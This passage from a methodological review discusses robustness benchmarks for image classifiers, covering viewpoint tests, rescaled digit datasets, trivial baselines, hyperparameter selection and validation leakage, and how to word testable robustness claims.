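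The first dataset has 8,200 household products, each rendered from 72 directions. CLIP's top five predictions included the right category for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of uncommon views and 3.0% of accidental ones. On video frames of real objects, its first prediction was right for 78.6% of stable views, 68.5% of uncommon views and 48.4% of accidental ones.

Failures on uncommon views are better evidence of a weakness than failures on accidental views. A person might also fail to recognise a painting from its edge, and in the videos the accidental group includes objects temporarily hidden by something else. Unstable views are by definition only 3% of the total, so an average over all views would barely show the problem.

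CLIP's features contain more information about accidental views than its guesses reflect. When Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained one extra layer on the models' features for the household products, accuracy on accidental views was 63.2% for CLIP and 79.9% for the best of the nine models. The extra layer may have partly learned which categories tend to look like a thin line, without recovering the object's shape.

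*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) shows how much harder rotation is to handle in real photographs than in rendered images. It tests 31 versions of pretrained models on 125 objects. The benchmark ranks 162 computer-rendered views of each object by how closely their features match those of a query image. If the features capture pose, the top-ranked views should show the object at nearly the same angle as the query. On average, 7.7% of the top five matches were more than 90 degrees off when the query was another rendered view, compared with 44.2% when it was a real photograph.

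Renderings and photographs show the same objects, but the photographs add clutter, changing light and things that block the view. A test on clean renderings therefore greatly overstates how well models handle photographs, even though it includes rotation in depth, which digits lack. Larger models were not reliably better. A model with 21 million parameters scored highest on photographs, slightly ahead of one with 1.1 billion, though the difference was within the margin of error.

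PoseBench tests whether a model's features reveal an object's pose, not whether a classifier names the object correctly, so it does not measure robustness in the usual sense. Yeasmin and colleagues crop and rescale every object, which leaves rotation as the main difference in pose. A classifier that was very robust because it discarded pose would do badly on this benchmark.

### Rescaled digits and garments

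Rescaled versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST let researchers study size with far fewer resources. Jansson and Lindeberg introduced MNIST Large Scale in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales* (2020). They resized the digits to between half and eight times their original size, placed them on a 112-by-112-pixel black canvas, and then smoothed and sharpened them to remove traces of the enlargement.

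*Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (2021) trained networks on digits of one size and tested them on others. An ordinary convolutional network lost much of its accuracy once the size changed by more than a factor of about 1.4. The paper compared it with scale-channel networks, which run the same small network on up to 17 rescaled copies of the image. When these networks took the maximum or average of the results, the training size changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points for digits between one and four times the original size. When an extra trained layer combined the results instead, they did no better than the ordinary network. The extra layer had never received useful signals from sizes missing in training, so it couldn't learn to use them.

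Because the canvas is black, no background changes along with the digit, so researchers can trace the failure to that layer. The black canvas also removes the main difficulty that small objects cause in photographs. A digit at its original size fills at most 3% of the canvas, about half the share of the smallest objects in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, but networks trained at that size recognise it about as well as larger digits.

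A failure on digits can still be informative. In *Just a Matter of Scale?* (2022), Altstidl and colleagues tested networks on STIR, a dataset of digits and other objects between 17 and 64 pixels wide. Most networks lost accuracy as the digits' size moved away from the training sizes, especially when the digits were smaller. Several designs did no better than an ordinary network.

The rescaled Fashion-MNIST of Perzanowski and Lindeberg adds grey levels and what they call "very rudimentary textures". Their multi-scale networks classified about 93% of garments correctly at the training size. Accuracy fell by 4 to 7 percentage points at half that size and by almost nothing at double. When the garments were also off-centre, a version that used the strongest response from anywhere in the image did about as well across sizes.

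On rescaled CIFAR-10 photographs, similar networks scored 85% to 86% at the original size and lost 8 to 10 points at half size and 7 to 9 at double. Perzanowski and Lindeberg suggest background textures as one possible reason, but they also mention the mirrored borders they used to fill the frame around smaller pictures. The objects in CIFAR-10 also varied in size already, so the comparison doesn't isolate texture. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2026) adds a harder dataset of rescaled photographs, based on STL-10, and reports that deeper networks of this type generalise well there too, over a fourfold range of sizes.

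Rescaling a picture also differs from moving a camera. Someone who walks towards a coat starts to see the weave of its cloth, but enlarging a 28-by-28-pixel picture of the coat only makes its pixels smoother. As an object shrinks in view, a fine pattern on it blends into a uniform shade, but a plain digit has no pattern to lose. These datasets can therefore be used to test how a network responds to changes in an outline's size, but not how it responds to texture that appears or disappears with distance.

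Researchers can restore some of the difficulty these datasets lack with little effort, as Textured MNIST and *DiagViB-6* do for digits. They could also test a classifier trained on CelebA's aligned images on the uncropped originals, where faces vary more in size and position. None of these changes adds rotation in depth to digits, because a handwritten digit is flat.

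## How to choose testbeds and word the claim

A dataset can test a claim only if it varies in the ways the claim depends on. Digits on a black background, for instance, can't show whether a classifier works on new backgrounds. The procedure below starts with checks that need little or no training, so many weak claims will fail before anyone runs large experiments.

| Step | Sign of failure | Cost |
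|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim, including the attack or shift it covers | No result could contradict it | None |
| 2. List the factors it depends on, such as pixel values, backgrounds or the number of cues | The list omits a factor that mattered in earlier experiments | Some reading |
| 3. Check which of these factors vary in the dataset | A factor on the list hardly varies | Minutes of computing, plus any labelling by hand |
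| 4. Run a trivial baseline | It does almost as well as the new method | One network for a filter; for ordinary training, as many trials as the new method had |
| 5. Change the pixel values, keep the content and retrain | The method loses its lead while clean accuracy holds up | One training run per method and version |
| 6. Change one other factor, then move to natural images | The method stops working when that factor changes | From minutes per network on digits to days on large photographs |
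| 7. Compare the order of the methods on each dataset | The order changes, or the scores are too close to give one | No extra training if every method went through steps 5 and 6 |

The claim "our method ignores spurious features" is too vague to test because it specifies no feature and no comparison. A testable version is "given gender labels for the validation images, our method classifies blond men in CelebA more accurately than ordinary training tuned with the same number of trials". This version also includes the use of gender labels, a condition that is easy to leave out.

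### Trivial baselines

The right baseline depends on the claim. For an L-infinity defence, it is binarisation, which the researcher should attack as hard as they attack the defence, including with attacks that don't need gradients. For noise, it is a slight blur before classification, which weakens isolated bright pixels but leaves most strokes readable. For spurious correlations, it is ordinary training with well-chosen settings, or training on a dataset balanced by discarding images.

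In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried both baselines for spurious correlations. They ran each of seven methods on each dataset with 50 random combinations of settings, five times per combination. On CelebA's blond-hair task, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, ahead of JTT at 75.6%, though JTT's scores varied a lot between runs. Group DRO reached 86.9%.

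Cutting every group to the size of the smallest gave 85.6%, within the run-to-run variation of group DRO. That leaves 1,387 images per group, which together make up 3.4% of the training set. A pretrained network evidently needs few images for this task. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether methods can still improve on simple balancing on such benchmarks.

A less carefully tuned baseline leaves much more room for improvement, as the comparison of PDE with two CelebA baselines showed. *NeuronTune* (2025) lists ordinary training at only 47.2% on the same task, with models chosen by average validation accuracy.

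### How tuning creates apparent gains

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing domain generalisation methods on equal terms. In domain generalisation, a network trains on several kinds of images, called domains, and is then tested on a new one. One of DomainBed's seven datasets contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ordinary training and eight other methods, each with 20 random settings per test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

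When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings in the same way for every method, none beat the average of ordinary training by more than one point. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, including one with paintings and sketches, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They suspect that their larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning explain this, and add that other methods might improve with the same steps.

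Their results on Coloured MNIST show how much the method of choosing settings matters. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with the dataset. IRM looks for features on which the same final layer works best in every training domain. The accuracies are averages over the domains held out for testing.

| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Difference |
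|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | +2.1 |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | +11.7 |

A paper that took IRM's score from the last row and the baseline's from the first would report a gain of 18 points.

The first row is low because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the two standard training domains. On validation images pooled from both, a network that relies on colour gets about 85% right, while one that relies on shape gets 75%. Choosing the network with the higher validation score therefore selects the one that fails when the colours are reversed.

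Later work has mostly confirmed that ordinary training is hard to beat. *ERM++* (2023) matched or exceeded more complicated methods by using ordinary training with better choices of training length, starting weights and regularisation. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative training objective that was significantly better overall, so the difficulty isn't limited to images. The most reliable alternative beat ordinary training in only 52.9% of runs.

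A single training setting can matter more than the choice of method. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, the size of each training step. Accuracy on test images without the spurious correlation changed by up to about 50 points. On their version of Coloured MNIST, the accuracy gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. They recommend high learning rates as a baseline for any new method. Their experiments took 400 hours on four graphics cards, but a learning-rate sweep on digits alone should need far less computing time.

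### Why validation images should not come from the test conditions

Tuning settings on images from the test conditions is a way of training on those conditions, and it can also produce a gain from luck alone. Suppose 20 networks would each classify 85% of all blond men correctly, and a researcher picks the one that scores best on a sample of 180. Each score has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the best of 20 independent scores would average about 90%, while an equally accurate baseline run once would average 85%. In practice this gap would be smaller, because the networks make many of the same mistakes.

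A separate test set removes this luck, but the researcher has still picked settings to suit a shift the method was supposed to handle without having seen it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark. They ask researchers who do it to say so and to limit how often they check the method on the test domain. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) still chooses its models this way, though it says so.

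Group labels in the validation set reveal similar information. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy, without such labels, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. JTT, which needs no group labels in training, lost 20 points. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that every method in its comparison uses group information to choose the final model. Researchers who claim that a method works "without group labels" should therefore specify whether that includes validation.

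Validation images that resemble the training data can hide a network's reliance on a spurious cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to recognise smiles on 800 CelebA faces, with a watermark whose opacity matched the label 98% of the time. Its validation accuracy was 94.0%, but its worst-group accuracy on balanced test images was 7.3%.

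Averaging over groups had limited benefit because each rare group had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In one blond-hair experiment, Delzer and Bender had to choose the layer at which a method would remove gender information. Layer 1 scored best on the validation images, but layer 6 scored best on the test images.

Another option is to hold out whole training domains, which is meant to imitate meeting a new domain. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) developed such a selection rule on two datasets, then tested it unchanged on two others. All 14 settings the rule chose looked more robust on the held-out training domains than those chosen by ordinary validation, but only five did better on the new domain. The average gain was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0, so a modest benefit or harm is possible.

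None of these rules suits every claim, so a paper should report its rule as part of the method. For a claim about unfamiliar changes, it makes sense to tune on changes of a different kind from those in the test. Mu and Gilmer left 16 of their 31 candidate corruptions out of MNIST-C, and a researcher could tune on any of those that don't closely resemble the test corruptions.

### Changing one factor at a time

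Smoothing digits or saturating photographs, as Ding and colleagues did, changes the pixel values but leaves most of the content unchanged. The researcher should retrain every method on the altered images, because otherwise the experiment tests robustness to corruption. Retraining ordinary networks on digits takes little computation, but adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about eleven times as much.

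For spurious correlations, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, made SpuCoMNIST, which places digits in five classes on coloured patches. The colour matches the class in 99.5% of the training images, and the experimenter can change the size of the patch without touching the digit. The worst-group accuracies were as follows:

| Coloured patch | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
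|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| Medium | 66.0% | 65.0% | 90.4% |
| Small | 97.0% | 94.8% | 96.6% |

JTT's lead of 76 points over ordinary training disappeared when the patch shrank to medium size. With the large patch, wrong labels on 0.1% of the training images lowered group DRO's score from 74.8% to 56.9%. Testing only large patches and perfect labels would miss both effects.

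Moving to natural images changes many factors at once and usually introduces a pretrained network. On Waterbirds, training with balanced groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% with a pretrained network and 50.6% without pretraining, which is about chance. So a high score on Waterbirds depends heavily on what the network learned from ImageNet. SpuCoAnimals is large enough to train on from scratch, and worst-group accuracies there ranged from 9.5% for ordinary training to 49.1% for balanced groups with augmented images.

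### Comparing the order of methods

Scores usually fall on harder images, so a lower score alone says little about whether the first testbed was misleading. It is more informative to check whether the better method is still better. Kendall's τ summarises this by comparing every pair of methods on two datasets:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

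Kendall's τ is 1 if two datasets rank the methods in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods on several datasets, including CelebA's blond-hair task and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose colour cast depends on the hospital. In the versions with one rare group, nine of the ten pairs of methods change order between CelebA and Camelyon17, so τ is −0.8. One method, which adds generated images in which the spurious cue has changed, scored 10 points higher than DFR on CelebA and 6 points lower on Camelyon17. Three of the nine reversals involve gaps of less than a point on both datasets, so τ somewhat overstates the disagreement.

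Sometimes the scores are too close to rank the methods. On Rotated MNIST, all nine methods in DomainBed scored between 97.9% and 98.1% with settings chosen on the training domains. Retraining the networks may also erase a small lead. In 11 of Zaveri's 14 comparisons, the better choice of settings changed from one training run to another.

A change in how methods rank from one dataset to another doesn't show which dataset is the better guide. Bell and colleagues' three requirements can help rule out a poor benchmark, and the claim should determine which of the remaining datasets matters more.

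### An invented example

In an invented example, a team writes that its new defence "makes image classifiers robust to adversarial attacks". The first step is to narrow the claim to the team's MNIST result: "On MNIST, the defence classifies 94% of digits correctly under our strongest attacks when each pixel can change by up to 0.3."

The team then lists what the result might depend on, including pixel values, image size and the norm. A histogram shows that most pixels are black or white, and every image is 28 by 28 pixels. The team now begins the claim with "On small, nearly black-and-white digits" instead of "On MNIST" to warn readers that it may not cover photographs.

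Next, the team puts binarisation, which rounds each pixel to black or white, in front of an ordinary network and runs the same attacks. This baseline reaches 91% robust accuracy, compared with 94% for the defence. On 10,000 test digits, a three-point lead is too large to come from the choice of images, although it could still vary between training runs. The claim becomes: "On small, nearly black-and-white digits, the defence reaches 94% robust accuracy, three points more than rounding the pixels."

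Similar scores don't prove that the defence works by rounding, so the team smooths the digits and retrains everything. Clean accuracy stays at 98%, but robust accuracy falls to 61% for the defence and 55% for binarisation. Smoothing lowers most defences' scores, so the team also compares these results with adversarial training, which falls only from 93% to 82%. The team now writes: "The defence resists changes of up to 0.3 on nearly black-and-white digits, but loses much of its robustness when the strokes have grey edges."

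On Fashion-MNIST, the defence scores 35% and adversarial training 63%. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, they score 18% and 46%. The defence leads by one point on the original digits, and adversarial training leads on the other three datasets. The final claim is: "On nearly black-and-white digits, the defence is about as robust as adversarial training to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It is less robust on smoothed digits, garments and photographs."

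This claim could still be worth publishing. If the defence trains much faster than adversarial training, it might suit software that reads scanned black-and-white forms, as long as an attacker can make only small changes to each pixel.

### What each kind of data can support

The table assumes strong attacks, well-tuned baselines and a stated rule for choosing settings.

| Claim | What MNIST-like data can support | What CelebA can support | Further test needed |
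|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity defence | Robustness on simple images at a stated budget, if the defence clearly beats binarisation | Robustness for one yes-or-no attribute of aligned faces | Attacks designed for the defence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on fine textures such as PathMNIST |
| Corruption robustness | Resistance to damaged outlines, and to noise on a plain background | Resistance to added blur, noise or lighting changes on faces | ImageNet-C for networks trained on clean photographs, LAION-C for web-trained models, and real photographs with the same kind of change |
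| Resistance to a known cue | Less reliance on a cue whose size and strength the experimenter controls | Fewer errors on a labelled group, such as blond men | More classes and groups, as in SpuCoAnimals, and a second cue, as in UrbanCars |
| Resistance to unknown cues | Discovery of a simple cue that the method received no information about, including during tuning | Very little, because scores for labelled groups can miss cues such as hair length | Natural images with several cues that played no part in tuning, and a search for new cues afterwards |
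| Pose robustness | Tolerance of shifts, rescaling and rotation in the plane on an empty background | Tolerance of some head turns at a nearly fixed size and position | Photographs of solid objects from many angles, with size, position and background varied separately |
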